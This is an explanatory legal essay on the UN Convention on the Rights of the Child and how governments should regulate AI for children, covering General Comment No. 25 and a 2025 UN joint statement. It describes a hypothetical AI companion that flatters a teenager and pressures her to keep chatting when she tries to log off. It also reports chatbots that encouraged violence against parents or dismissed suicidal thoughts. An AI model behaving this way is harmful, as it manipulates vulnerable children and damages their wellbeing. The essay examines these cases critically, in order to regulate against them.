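# Children's right to development and the regulation of AI: what the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires of governments

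## What the Convention says about a child's development, and whom it binds

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* is a treaty on the civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights of people under 18. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 20 November 1989, and it came into force on 2 September 1990. A country that ratifies it becomes a State party and owes the treaty's duties to every child within its jurisdiction. The Convention predates the public World Wide Web and doesn't mention computers, but governments now have to apply it to chatbots, classroom software and talking toys. Much of the argument about how to do so concerns article 6, which protects a child's life, survival and development.

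Under article 6 of the Convention, States parties recognise that every child has an inherent right to life, and they must "ensure to the maximum extent possible the survival and development of the child". Lawyers call the developmental part of that sentence the child's right to development. The Convention does not define "development", and the definition in general use comes from *General Comment No. 5* (2003) of the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The Committee consists of 18 independent experts who review how States carry out the Convention, and its general comments explain how it interprets the treaty. It expects States to read "development" broadly, as a "holistic concept" that includes physical, mental, spiritual, moral, psychological and social development, and to aim at the optimal development of all children.

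Most of the Committee's list is already in the Convention. Articles 27 and 32, on living standards and child labour, refer to physical, mental, spiritual, moral and social development, so the Committee added only "psychological". That word is the closest to the worry about chatbots, though "mental" arguably covers the same ground.

Article 6 was a compromise. According to Sutherland's *The Child's Right to Life, Survival and Development*, a 2015 study of the article, the first Polish draft of the Convention left out the right to life, survival and development. After Barbados pointed out the gap, India proposed that States should create an environment, "within their capacities and constitutional processes", that would ensure survival and healthy development. The final text keeps only the duty to ensure survival and development, without mentioning capacities or an environment. Delegates spent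 most of the debate on "survival", which Venezuela wanted to remove and the World Health Organization's observer defended as a UN term covering immunisation, breastfeeding and disease control.

### The articles that give the right its content

Article 6(2) is too general to decide many cases on its own. In *The Child's Right to Development*, Peleg (2019) counts five other articles that mention development and finds that they protect eight aspects of it, including personality and talent. Several more articles are relevant to development without using the word.

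The Committee treats four articles as general principles for reading all the others: article 2 on non-discrimination, article 3 on best interests, article 6, and article 12 on the child's views. Under article 3 the child's best interests must be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The word "a" means that other interests may also count. In General Comment No. 5 the Committee asks every legislature, ministry and court to consider systematically how a decision will affect children, even indirectly. That would include a general AI statute that never mentions children. Article 3 lists welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislative bodies, but not software companies, so the principle affects a company's design decisions mainly through the laws that a State makes.

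Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Article 13 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. States may restrict that freedom only by law and only where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. The child's own development is not among these grounds, so a government that wants to keep children off a service for the sake of their development has to justify the restriction on grounds of health or morals. Article 17 requires States to ensure access to material from diverse sources and to encourage guidelines against injurious material. Article 16 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a child's privacy and correspondence. A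 monitoring tool used by a parent or company can therefore raise a privacy problem under article 16 even if it shields the child from the injurious material that article 17 addresses.

Article 18 gives parents the primary responsibility for a child's upbringing and development, and article 5 requires States to respect their guidance so long as they give it "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The principle of evolving capacities is that children gain competence and independence gradually, so the balance between protection and freedom must change with age. A rule that treats a five-year-old and a seventeen-year-old alike therefore needs a special reason. Article 18 also obliges States to assist parents, so it is hard to defend a law that simply tells parents to supervise a product whose workings they cannot inspect.

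Four articles protect children from harm, and they differ in scope. Article 19 covers violence, abuse, neglect and exploitation, but only while the child is in the care of a parent, guardian or other carer, a description that doesn't fit a chatbot company well. Article 34 covers sexual exploitation and abuse by anyone. Article 32 covers economic exploitation and harmful work. Article 36 covers all other exploitation that prejudices any aspect of the child's welfare. Whether a company exploits a child in this sense when it profits from the child's attention or data is an open question, and much later regulation depends on the answer.

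Article 28 requires primary schooling to be compulsory and free. Article 29 requires education to aim at the fullest development of the child's personality, talents and abilities, so a classroom tool that merely raises test scores meets only part of that aim. Article 31 adds a right to rest, leisure and play suited to the child's age.

### A different right with the same name

Article 6(2) of the Convention is binding and concerns the growth of the individual child. It is easy to confuse with the UN's Declaration on the Right to Development, which is not binding and whose content States still dispute. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1986 by 146 votes to 1, the United States voting against, with 8 abstentions. Under its article 1, every person and all peoples may take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. *Declaration on the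 Right to Development*, Subedi's introductory note for the UN's legal library, explains that peoples as well as individuals hold this right, and that a State may even press a claim against other States. The Declaration grew out of decolonisation and the 1970s campaign for a new international economic order. A government that subsidises an AI industry in the name of national development may be acting on the Declaration, but the subsidy does not in itself do anything to fulfil article 6(2).

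### Respect, protect and fulfil

Article 2 requires States to "respect and ensure" the rights in the Convention. Human rights lawyers usually divide this obligation into duties to respect, protect and fulfil.

To respect a right, the State must keep its own officials from violating it. If a child-welfare agency lets a scoring model decide which children to remove from their families, and nobody weighs the individual child's interests or hears the child, the State itself has breached articles 3 and 12. To protect a right, the State must prevent others, including companies, from violating it. If a firm offers twelve-year-olds an AI companion (a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support) that steers conversations into sexual role-play, the State needs a law against this and an authority that enforces it. To fulfil a right, the State must supply what children lack,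 for instance by paying for reading software that recognises speech in a minority language that commercial developers ignore.

Companies are not parties to the Convention, so most law on children and AI falls under governments' duty to protect. Governments have considerable choice in how they meet this duty. Sutherland uses a distinction from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, between obligations of conduct, which require a specific act, and obligations of result, which let the State choose the means. The duty to ensure development looks mostly like an obligation of result. Article 6(2) does not specify whether a State should ban a harmful chatbot, require a safer design or set an age limit, but the measure must actually protect children and respect their other rights.

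### What a poor State and a rich State must do

Two phrases that readers often confuse determine how much effort the Convention requires of a State. Article 6(2) uses the phrase "to the maximum extent possible". Article 4, the general clause on implementation, obliges States to take all appropriate legislative, administrative and other measures for every right in the treaty. For economic, social and cultural rights, States must do so "to the maximum extent of their available resources" and, where needed, with international cooperation.

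The clause on resources applies to economic, social and cultural rights, but not to civil and political rights. A government may cite a lack of money to explain why it builds schools slowly, but not to excuse officials who read children's private messages. However, the Committee says in General Comment No. 5 that there is no authoritative division between the two classes of rights, and it counts article 6 among the articles with civil and political elements.

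For the rights that do depend on resources, the Committee accepts "progressive realization", meaning that they may take time to achieve in full. Sutherland shows that this gives governments little room to delay. The Committee holds that the duty to move towards full realisation applies immediately, and the State must be able to demonstrate that it has used the resources it had. The Committee has also endorsed the minimum core obligations developed by the UN's committee on economic and social rights. These include providing essential food, primary health care, basic shelter and basic education, and every State must give them priority whatever its income. In hard times the economic and social rights committee looks for low-cost programmes aimed at the worst-off, and asks whether the State sought help from abroad. In 2007 the Committee on the Rights of the Child added that resources include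 people, technology, organisation and information as well as money.

Applied to AI, this would let a poor State put vaccination and primary schools ahead of a laboratory that tests chatbots, but the State would still have to take cheap measures. It can ban the sale of pupils' records by adding one clause to a contract for school software, and a regulator with few engineers can ask a richer country's regulator for its test results, the sort of cooperation article 4 envisages. A rich State that already pays an authority to test prams and car seats would struggle to show that it could not afford to test a talking toy. Rich States also have a duty to help other countries implement the Convention.

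These applications are inferences from the general rules, which are imprecise. The Committee acknowledged in 2007 that the "maximum extent" is difficult to measure. Sutherland also warns that because article 6(2) touches every area of a child's life, it may spread a government's efforts so thinly that the duty becomes meaningless, especially where money is short.

### Who is bound, and who checks

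The United Nations treaty register lists 196 parties and 140 signatories. Committee chair Sophie Kiladze gave the same number of parties as of 30 January 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of the Child Closes One Hundredth Session* (2026). The United States is the only UN member outside the treaty. It signed on 16 February 1995, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's treaty table, but has not ratified. Signature alone creates a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose and gives the Committee no power to review American conduct under the Convention. Sutherland notes that the treaty nonetheless contributed to the Supreme Court's 2005 decision to end the death penalty for crimes committed under the age of 18.

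The Convention's obligations vary somewhat among the states that have ratified it, because states may enter reservations that exclude or modify particular provisions. Reservations must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and the Committee has complained about some that subordinate the whole Convention to national or religious law. Whether a child can rely on the treaty in a national court depends on the country's legal system.

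The weight of general comments is disputed. UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of the Child Opens One Hundredth Session* (2026) reports that the Committee adopted 26 in its first 35 years. In January 2026 it was still drafting another, on access to justice. UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of the Child Holds Seventeenth Informal Meeting* (2026) reports that several governments objected at a meeting that month that general comments are not negotiated between States, do not reflect States' views and do not bind them. Kiladze likewise described the Committee's joint statement on AI with other UN bodies as "not an international obligation but the authoritative guidance of the Committee".

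The governments are right that the Committee's general comments are not themselves binding. But the treaty is, and they set up the Committee to monitor it, so a government that rejects the Committee's reading has to defend a better reading of the same words. This is harder when a comment stays close to the treaty's text, as the definition of development does. Recommendations for particular technical safeguards, such as those in general comment No. 25 (2021) on the digital environment, go further beyond the text, and a State can more plausibly answer that it protects children by other means.

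Each State party must report to the Committee within two years of joining and every five years after that. The Committee questions the State's delegation in Geneva and then publishes recommendations, called "concluding observations". The State should describe in its next report what it did about them. The Committee cannot fine anyone. A cash shortage across the UN cut its sessions in 2025 from three to two. It reviewed 15 reports in the year to January 2026 and had 56 waiting, while 196 parties reporting every five years would submit about 39 a year. At the recent pace, the backlog alone would take nearly four years to clear, and many of the AI products described in a report would be off the market before the Committee discussed them.

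A separate treaty, the Optional Protocol on a communications procedure, lets children or their representatives bring complaints to the Committee, normally after they have tried domestic remedies. Only 53 States have accepted it. Complaints are made against the State, so a child harmed by a chatbot would have to argue that the government failed in its duty to protect. The Committee can find a violation and recommend a remedy, and it can also open inquiries into grave or systematic violations. Committee member Hynd Ayoubi Idrissi told the January meeting that the Committee had received nearly 1,000 complaints, registered 276 and decided 179, and that States had carried out around 95 per cent of its decisions. That rate is high for a body that cannot enforce its decisions, though it covers only States that volunteered for the procedure. The 19 decisions of the January 2026 session concerned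 deportation, age tests for unaccompanied migrants, family reunification and contact with parents, and none concerned consumer technology.

### The future adult and the present child

The holistic definition leaves open whether the right protects the adult the child will become or the life the child is living now. Peleg read every general comment and concluding observation that the Committee issued between 1993 and 2016. He found that the Committee links almost every right to development but says very little about what the right to development itself means. *'Human beings' or 'human becomings'* (Gutierrez-Vicario, 2021), a favourable review of Peleg's book, reports his finding that the Convention's drafters often spoke of protecting development but rarely asked what it was.

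Peleg attributes this to a view of children as "human becomings" who are unfinished, passive and in need of protection, and whose childhood matters for the adult it produces. He traces this view through developmental psychology and finds a clear example in the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who wrote in 1911 that childhood is the period in which the individual "does not yet exist". A rival view emerged in the 1970s, which sees children as "human beings" already able to take part in shaping their own lives. Peleg combines the two in a "hybrid" conception that values the process of growing up, the adult the child will become and the child's present life. He argues that children should influence, and in some cases decide, the course of their own development. He draws here on the capability approach, a theory of justice that judges how well people's lives go by what they are really able to do and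 be.

The Convention supports both halves of the hybrid. Article 29 includes preparation for responsible adult life among the aims of education, while play, privacy and the right to a hearing would make sense even for a child who was never going to grow up. Not every scholar gives article 6(2) so much independent weight. Peleg names Manfred Nowak and Geraldine Van Bueren among writers who discuss development mainly as a derivative of other rights. On that approach, a lawyer would do better to argue directly from health, education or privacy. In a 2017 critique, Karl Hanson and Laura Lundy question the Committee's "so-called" general principles, and with them the special rank of article 6. Under the hybrid, a regulator must consider both the present and the future, but has no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Sutherland's worry about breadth also applies, since Peleg makes a very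 wide right wider.

A hypothetical case illustrates the conflict. A fifteen-year-old girl spends two hours most evenings with an AI companion. The program stores what she writes, agrees with nearly all of it, and sends a message urging her to stay whenever she tries to log off. She says it is the only place where she can talk about her parents' divorce.

An official focused on the girl's adult life will want to know whether using the chatbot will leave her with fewer friends at twenty-five, or less able to cope with disagreement. Answering that requires a ten-year follow-up study, which cannot exist for a new product, so the official must either wait or restrict the chatbot as a precaution. The official will give little weight to what the girl says about the chatbot, except as a clue to how she will turn out.

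An official who starts from her present life can decide without the follow-up, because the log-off message already influences her. The stored confidences raise a question under article 16 whatever happens to her later, and under article 12 her own account deserves real weight. This official would probably forbid the message, limit the storage and let her keep the chatbot, because a ban would rely on a forecast to take away something she values. The weakness of this approach is that her contentment at fifteen may be poor evidence that the product is good for her, as bad results in the follow-up would later show.

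Peleg's hybrid approach would support adopting the design rules at once, studying long-term effects alongside them, and postponing a decision on a ban until the results came in. If the user were six, her attachment to the program would weigh much less against a restriction, because article 12 ties the weight of a child's views to age and maturity.

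## How the Committee applied the Convention to digital technology in 2021

In February 2021 the Committee adopted *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights in relation to the digital environment*, its first full guidance on what the Convention requires of governments online. Its 125 paragraphs cover the four general principles and the general duties of States, then particular rights such as privacy, health, education and play. In paragraph 2 the Committee defines the digital environment as including artificial intelligence, robotics, automated systems, algorithms and implant technology. This definition plainly covers chatbots, although no paragraph mentions them.

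Paragraph 4 extends the scope to technology that affects children who never go online. *UNCRC General Comment No. 25* (2024), explanatory notes from 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, gives an example from Australia. A system for detecting welfare fraud, which the notes describe as AI, proved inaccurate and caused many families to lose their payments, reducing the household income of children who had never used the system.

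### From draft to final text

Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, had worked on a call for such a general comment three years before the draft appeared. The Committee issued a concept note in March 2019 and a full draft in August 2020. *Invitation to comment on a General Comment on children's rights*, a notice from the German foundation Stiftung Digitale Chancen, gives 15 November 2020 as the deadline for comments. The Committee received 142 submissions from governments, UN agencies, companies, charities, academics and children's groups. It also drew on workshops with 709 children in 28 countries, including migrant children, children with disabilities and children living on the streets. 5Rights Foundation chaired the steering committee that developed the text, according to its *Five years of General comment No. 25*.

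The most important change between the draft and the final text concerned the child's best interests. The Committee's official draft, *General Comment on children's rights in relation to the digital environment*, contained the treaty's formula that these are "a primary consideration". The next sentence went further by calling on States to contrast potential harms to children with the "assumed interests and rights of others", and then apply the child's best interests "as the determining principle".

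The two formulas can produce different laws. Suppose a government wants every chatbot company to scan all conversations, including those of adults, for signs that a user is a child in distress. If children's best interests are the determining principle and scanning helps children, that decides the question in favour of scanning. If their best interests are a primary consideration, the government must give them serious weight but may still decide that scanning everyone's private messages is too intrusive.

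CRIN, a children's rights organisation, asked the Committee to delete the word "assumed", because States are obliged to weigh the rights of others. The Committee deleted the whole sentence. Paragraph 12 of the final text uses only the phrase "a primary consideration". Under paragraph 13, States should also have regard for all of children's rights, including their rights to information, to protection from harm and to be heard, and should be open about the criteria they used. The Committee was right to drop the sentence, since article 3 of the Convention says "a primary consideration" and a general comment cannot amend it. The Convention's drafters knew how to write a stronger test, and did so in article 21, on adoption, where best interests are "the paramount consideration".

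The final wording still affects companies. *Principle 2*, guidance on best interests in LSE's research archive, says that children's wellbeing, growth, development and agency deserve at least as much consideration as business interests. That is a sensible reading, though neither article 3 nor paragraph 12 specifies the relative weight of the two. In *The evolving digital landscape and best interests of the child*, written for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, Özkul and Vosloo (2026) report that governments increasingly write the best interests principle into digital policy but have little guidance on how to apply it.

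In the first round of comments, Global Partners Digital (2019), an organisation that works on human rights online, wanted the Committee to name specific harms such as violence and exploitation, because many States had used the vaguer word "harm" to justify restricting children's rights. Paragraph 14 does list specific risks, from gambling to incitement to suicide. Paragraph 15 still begins with the general statement that the use of digital devices "should not be harmful", which a government could quote in support of almost any restriction. However, paragraph 50 allows limits on information only on the grounds in article 13.

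### How strongly the Committee worded its demands

Nearly every recommendation in the general comment uses the word "should". The Committee changed "shall" to "should" in several places in the draft, presumably because a general comment cannot create new duties. The recommendations differ in the verb that follows "should".

| Wording | Example | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| "prohibit by law" | Commercial profiling or targeting of children on the basis of their digital records | 42 |
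| "require" | Published assessments by companies of their impact on children's rights | 38 |
| "require" | Privacy protection built into products that affect children | 70 |
| "ensure" | Services that suit children's evolving capacities | 20 |
| "ensure" | No use of automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions | 62 |
| "encourage" | Clear labels on content, for example about age or trustworthiness | 55 |
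| "may also be needed" | Regulation of design that undermines development | 96 |

The Committee never announced such a ranking, and the middle of the table needs careful reading. "Ensure" is the Convention's own verb in article 6(2), where it reads mostly as an obligation of result, even though it sounds softer than "require". "Require" and "prohibit by law" also specify the means, which is rules that bind companies. A government could meet an "ensure" recommendation through a strong regulator, public procurement or a statute, so long as the result followed. "Encourage" is much weaker, and a government can satisfy it with guidance or a grant.

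Changes from the draft suggest that the Committee chose these verbs deliberately. The draft's privacy section told States only to "encourage" privacy by design, meaning privacy protection built into a product from the start, although a passage on online crime already used "require". The final privacy section also uses "require". The Committee also added profiling to the ban proposed in paragraph 42, which had covered only targeting.

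Safety by design, the equivalent approach to preventing harm, has a narrower basis in the Committee's text than its supporters sometimes suggest. The Committee uses the phrase together with "require" in paragraphs 77, 88 and 116, but these concern anonymous accounts, dangerous relatives, and crimes such as fraud and identity theft. A general duty to design safe products has to be derived from the paragraphs on business.

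### What States should demand of companies

Because the Convention doesn't bind companies, the Committee could reach them only through governments. Paragraph 35 says that businesses "should respect children's rights" and prevent and remedy abuses, while States "have the obligation" to ensure that businesses do so. In a joint letter for the fifth anniversary of the text, 5Rights Foundation (2026) and its co-signatories called it "unambiguous" that responsibility for age-appropriate design "lies squarely with tech companies". This fairly describes who has to change the product, but it leaves out the State, the only party whose failure the Committee can review.

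Under paragraphs 36 to 39, the State should pass and enforce laws so that companies do not let their services contribute to violations of children's rights, and it should make sure that children and parents have prompt and effective remedies. It should require companies to carry out "due diligence", which means looking for and dealing with ways their products could damage children's rights, and to publish the impact assessments that form part of this work. The State should also investigate and punish companies that abuse children's rights (the word "punish" was not in the draft).

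Another late change bears directly on AI. In the draft, businesses could be "complicit" in violence against children, which assumes that somebody else commits it. Under paragraph 37 of the final text, they can also "cause or contribute to" violations, including through "the design and operation of digital services". The draft's wording would have fitted badly when a chatbot encourages a child to hurt herself, because there is no other user whom the company failed to stop, as there usually is when a child is harmed on a social network.

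Under paragraph 39, which has the widest reach, states should require "all businesses that affect children's rights" in the digital environment to adopt codes and terms of service that meet the highest standards of ethics, privacy and safety, from engineering to marketing. This includes businesses that do not target children. A chatbot company that knew thirteen-year-olds were using its product could not avoid these requirements by stating in its terms that users must be 18.

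These paragraphs leave legislators with two problems. First, "highest standards" is an aspiration, and a court could not easily fine a company for missing it, so national law has to define the tests for compliance. Second, the Committee doesn't divide responsibility along a supply chain. One company may train a language model, another turn it into a companion app and a third put the app inside a toy. "All businesses" presumably covers all three, but a regulator has to decide which of them must test the model with children in mind and which must fix it.

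Many of these companies are also foreign. Under paragraph 48, States should "consider" measures for business activities abroad that have a reasonable link to the State. The United States has not ratified the Convention, so other governments cannot hold it to a treaty duty to supervise American developers. A State party therefore has to regulate the service where the child uses it.

### Would paragraph 62 forbid a tutoring program?

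In the last sentence of paragraph 62, under the heading of freedom of thought, conscience and religion, the Committee recommends that States ensure that nobody uses automated systems to "affect or influence" how children behave or feel, or to limit their development or opportunities. This is the most useful sentence in the document for anyone worried about AI companions, but it is far too broad if read literally.

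A program that teaches fractions to ten-year-olds might detect that a girl has added two denominators together, show her a diagram, give her an easier problem and congratulate her when she solves it. If she then tries again instead of giving up, and feels better about mathematics, the program has influenced both her behaviour and her emotions, so on the literal reading the State should stop it. The same would apply to an app that reminds a diabetic child to take insulin.

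The Committee cannot have meant to rule out all influence on children. In paragraph 97 it wants States to encourage digital technology that promotes healthy lifestyles, which is a way of influencing behaviour, and in paragraph 99 it welcomes digital tools for learning. Article 29 of the Convention directs education towards the development of the child's personality, and education cannot do that without influencing the child.

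The last sentence of paragraph 62 can be read more narrowly, as being about manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses the child's own judgement. In the second sentence, the Committee encourages States to adopt data protection rules and design standards against practices that "manipulate or interfere with" children's freedom of thought. The example given is emotional analytics, software that infers a person's feelings from a face, a voice or typed words. Under paragraph 61, automated processes similarly should not "supplant, manipulate or interfere with" children's ability to form opinions. On this reading, the last sentence of paragraph 62 states the result to be achieved and the second suggests the means.

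On this reading, States should prevent automated systems from manipulating children, especially by exploiting what the systems infer about children's feelings. States should also prevent these systems from limiting children's opportunities or development, even when no manipulation occurs. Open influence that serves the child's own learning or health remains lawful.

The fractions program passes. But suppose its maker wants longer sessions because they help to sell subscriptions, so it adds a camera that detects when the girl is bored and offers her a prize for staying another ten minutes. That version fails, even though the product is educational. The draft named education among the settings where automated systems infer a child's inner state, which suggests that the Committee had classrooms in mind too. A third version has no camera or prizes, but moves the girl to an easier course after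 one bad week and never shows her harder work again. This limits her development without manipulating her. The Committee added the words about opportunities and development after the draft, so they ought to have some effect of their own.

A wide reading of "affect or influence" would need exceptions for teaching, health care and safety warnings, and paragraph 62 contains none. This is a problem even if the Committee chose the phrase because manipulation is hard to prove and a wide rule protects children better than a narrow one. The narrower reading also has a weakness, because the Committee doesn't define manipulation. In the hypothetical case of the fifteen-year-old and her AI companion, the message urging her to stay whenever she tries to log off is fairly easy to classify, but the program's tendency to agree with nearly everything she writes is harder, because she can see that it agrees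 with her and may like it. A State that wanted to restrict this tendency would probably need evidence that it limits her development.

### Design that undermines development

Paragraph 96 comes closest to linking product design to the right to development. The Committee writes that measures "may also be needed" to keep children from using games and social media in unhealthy ways. It gives the example of regulating "digital design that undermines children's development and rights".

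The draft was firmer. It said that States should regulate to prevent "services that undermine children's development", and gave persuasive design, excessive gaming and age-inappropriate features as examples. In the final text, the sentence has a weaker verb and no examples, and it concerns only games and social media. An AI companion is neither, although a lawyer could argue that the same reasoning applies to any product built to hold a child's attention.

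Under paragraph 96, States should "regulate against known harms and proactively consider emerging research", and under paragraph 22 their measures may include precautionary ones. A State with solid evidence of harm should therefore act. If it has only early studies of a new product, it should examine them and may act before the science settles, but paragraph 96 contains no firm instruction to do so.

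Paragraph 110 better supports a law on engagement features, though it appears among the provisions on leisure and play. States should "ensure that businesses do not target children" with highly persuasive or gambling-like features, or with other techniques designed to put commercial interests ahead of the child's. The verb is stronger than in paragraph 96, and the paragraph covers leisure time in the digital environment as a whole, so it would apply to a chatbot that children use for fun. A regulator would have to prove that a technique was designed to put commercial interests first, rather than that it undermines development, which may take years of follow-up to show. A company's own records may be enough to show that it adopted the log-off message because the message lengthened sessions, and that it never asked how longer sessions affected children.

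### Its use in country reviews and national law

Two LSE studies examine how General comment No. 25 has been used since its adoption in 2021. One of them, *The impact of General comment No. 25 in the UNCRC review process* (Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025), analysed the 79 reviews of States parties between the adoption and July 2025. It looked for references to the general comment and related themes in reports by governments and other organisations, and in the Committee's questions and concluding observations. At first the references were uneven and mostly concerned sexual exploitation. By 2025 every review either cited the general comment or dealt in substance with children's rights online.

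This apparently complete success mainly measures how consistently the Committee follows its own guidance, because the Committee runs the reviews and writes the conclusions. The count also includes reviews that discussed the subject without citing the text. Uptake was stronger on online protection and data than on children's participation, impact assessments, remedies and corporate accountability. The paragraphs on business, which matter most for AI products, were therefore among those with less effect.

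Sylwander (2026), in *Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General comment No. 25*, looked for evidence outside the reviews as well. She searched legal and policy databases for references to the general comment, interviewed experts, held four regional consultations and received 22 submissions through an open call for evidence. She also searched the academic literature and found that 266 of 1,040 documents cited the general comment directly.

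Her summary singles out five countries:

- Brazil has a 2024 resolution and a 2025 statute that refer to the general comment expressly.
- In Ireland, civil society groups relied on it when they helped to shape the media regulator's online safety code, and the data protection authority used it in guidance on children's data.
- The Netherlands built a code of children's rights online on its principles.
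- Indonesia adopted a regulation in 2025 that mirrors its standards.
- Australia's online safety regulator relies on it in guidance about age assurance and privacy.

Sylwander reports a statute that cites the general comment in only one of the five, Brazil. Elsewhere its influence appears in the work of regulators, in codes and in similar wording, and the extent is hard to judge. Indonesia's regulation also drew on British, Irish and EU rules, so it might have looked much the same without the Committee. Sylwander acknowledges this problem and describes her cases as illustrations, not a systematic evaluation. She worked mainly from English sources. She found little sign that national or international courts cite the general comment.

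5Rights, which had chaired the steering committee for the general comment, paid for Sylwander's 2026 study, and she names 5Rights among the main "agents of change". The funding does not affect the Brazilian citations, which are on the public record. The broader claim that the general comment "reshaped the global conversation" is easier to doubt, because Sylwander did not compare countries that used it with countries that passed similar laws without it.

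### Is it too weak, or too old?

Governments have objected to the text mostly by arguing that it doesn't bind them. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on children's rights in the digital environment that took note of general comment No. 25. Sylwander calls this a strong political endorsement, but in UN resolutions "taking note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. The resolution passed by consensus, but Iran stated that general comments are not legally binding and do not represent the position of member States. Nigeria dissociated itself from the reference to the comment, complaining that the resolution treated children's privacy in an individualistic way and ignored parents' right to supervise. Iraq had reservations about children consenting to the sharing of their own data. In September 2024, governments agreed the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework on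 digital cooperation. It cites the Convention but not the general comment, even though child rights groups had campaigned for the comment's inclusion.

As with any general comment, the objection is weakest where the comment stays close to the Convention, as paragraph 37 does on protecting children from violence that companies cause. A government that ignored that paragraph would have trouble showing that it meets its duty to "respect and ensure" children's rights. The ban on commercial profiling in paragraph 42 is further from the Convention, which has only general words on privacy and exploitation. A State could reasonably argue that strict limits on the use of data would protect children just as well as a ban would.

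Nigeria's complaint is partly justified. Article 5 of the Convention protects parental guidance, and in paragraph 76 of the general comment the Committee accordingly accepts parental monitoring if it is proportionate and suits the child's evolving capacities. But in paragraph 86 the Committee favours guidance that helps parents to rely on empathy and respect "over prohibition or control". This advice about good parenting has little apparent basis in article 5.

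The second objection is that the text is out of date, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some twenty months after the general comment came out. The definition in paragraph 2 is wide enough to include whatever has appeared since, but the Committee was thinking of platforms on which people meet other people and look at material that other people have made. In paragraph 14 it sorts risks into content, contact, conduct and contract (the commercial terms on which a child uses a service), and a child's attachment to a program doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

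Some passages nevertheless remain relevant. In paragraph 15, the Committee says that digital devices should not replace children's in-person contact with each other or with their parents. AI companions have made that principle more pressing than it was in 2021. In paragraph 94, on health, the Committee recommends that trained people provide online counselling, under regulated oversight. A chatbot that offers therapy to a depressed fourteen-year-old, with no professional involved, falls short of that standard as written.

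Paragraph 78 suits today's technology less well. In it, the Committee says that online counselling services should be exempt from any rule that children need a parent's consent. The exemption makes sense for a helpline, since a child may be calling about the parent. But a company could now describe its AI companion as emotional support and claim the same exemption. The Committee adds that such services must meet high standards of privacy and child protection, so a legislator who adopts the exemption would be wise to limit it to those that meet the staffing and oversight conditions of paragraph 94.

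## What UN bodies have asked for on AI since 2025

The Committee has not written a general comment on AI, but it joined twelve other signatories in the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The statement is dated November 2025 but came out on 19 January 2026. The other signatories include UNICEF, UNESCO, the International Labour Organization, the UN human rights office and the UN special rapporteur on the sale and sexual exploitation of children. Two more signatories, Safe Online and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, belong to the UN system only loosely. Lennon's *From deepfakes to grooming* (2026) describes Safe Online as a UNICEF-backed investment platform for removing child sexual abuse material.

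Governments had no vote on the text, which the Committee adopted in September 2025 by silent procedure. Under this procedure, a text normally passes unless a member objects before a deadline. ITU's *Outcome of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting of the Council Working Group* (2026), the record of a meeting held on the day of the launch, reports some irritation. Australia asked whether States could review the text before signature, and Brazil said that the working group should be able to analyse it. An ITU director replied that such statements are not binding on member States. At the end of the meeting, the United States remarked that a document presented as an operational initiative among UN bodies contained policy language addressed to States.

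The American remark was accurate, since many of the recommendations are instructions to States. The process was also lighter than in 2021. More than 50 organisations took part, as did young people from over 15 countries. As with a general comment, the recommendations bind a State party only where they repeat the Convention itself.

The Joint Statement also acknowledges that the guidance is incomplete. It says that the Convention applies whatever the technology, but that existing guidance needs to be consolidated and, "where needed", expanded so that States can regulate effectively. Campaigners disagree. *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, a July 2026 letter from 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories, says that the challenge "is no longer knowing what to do". The Joint Statement was closer to the truth on liability, emotional attachment and consent,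 where guidance was incomplete.

### Liability and emotional attachment

Under recommendation 3(b), States should have laws that hold individuals, companies and public bodies responsible when AI harms children. These laws should cover civil, administrative and criminal responsibility, in proportion to the "actions or omissions" involved. In paragraphs 35 to 39 of general comment No. 25, the Committee had already asked States to investigate and punish companies. Covering omissions is useful for AI because the fault is often a company's failure to do something. A law that punished only actions might not reach a firm that releases a companion app without checking how it answers a suicidal fourteen-year-old, because the firm has taken no action against that child.

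The signatories don't explain how to divide responsibility among several companies. Suppose an app uses another developer's language model and encourages a boy to starve himself. His parents may be unable to show whose decision caused the reply, because both companies keep their test results secret. A legislature could make the app's maker liable to the family and let it recover the money from the model's developer. It could instead require both companies to prove they were not at fault, or leave the family to bring an ordinary negligence claim. All three options would arguably satisfy recommendation 3(b), but making the app's maker liable would give the child one obvious company to sue.

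Recommendation 4(f) calls for AI that mimics human interaction to have safeguards in its design "to prevent unhealthy emotional attachment by children". The 2021 text has no equivalent. UNICEF already knew of the danger by July 2025, when *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) described reports of companion chatbots that encouraged violence against parents or dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

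The signatories don't define "unhealthy", which makes 4(f) difficult to apply, since even a six-year-old's love for a teddy bear is an attachment. In the hypothetical case of the fifteen-year-old and her AI companion, the message urging her to stay online would clearly fall under 4(f). The program's memory is harder to judge, because a chatbot that remembers her parents' divorce is both more helpful and harder to leave. A regulator could look for signs of harm such as lost sleep or abandoned friends, but 4(f) concerns design, which happens before any child shows those signs. In practice the regulator would have to write rules for particular features: the character a chatbot plays, how readily it agrees, what it remembers and how it responds when a child wants to stop. Any law on emotional dependence, including the EU's, has the same problem of definition.

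UNICEF argues against waiting for better evidence, warning in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Motion*, its review of AI regulation, that effects on children may be harder to undo than to prevent. This is a good argument for removing a feature that children would hardly miss, such as the log-off message, but a weaker one for a complete ban, which would also deprive children of something they could not get back.

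### Children's data, and whose consent

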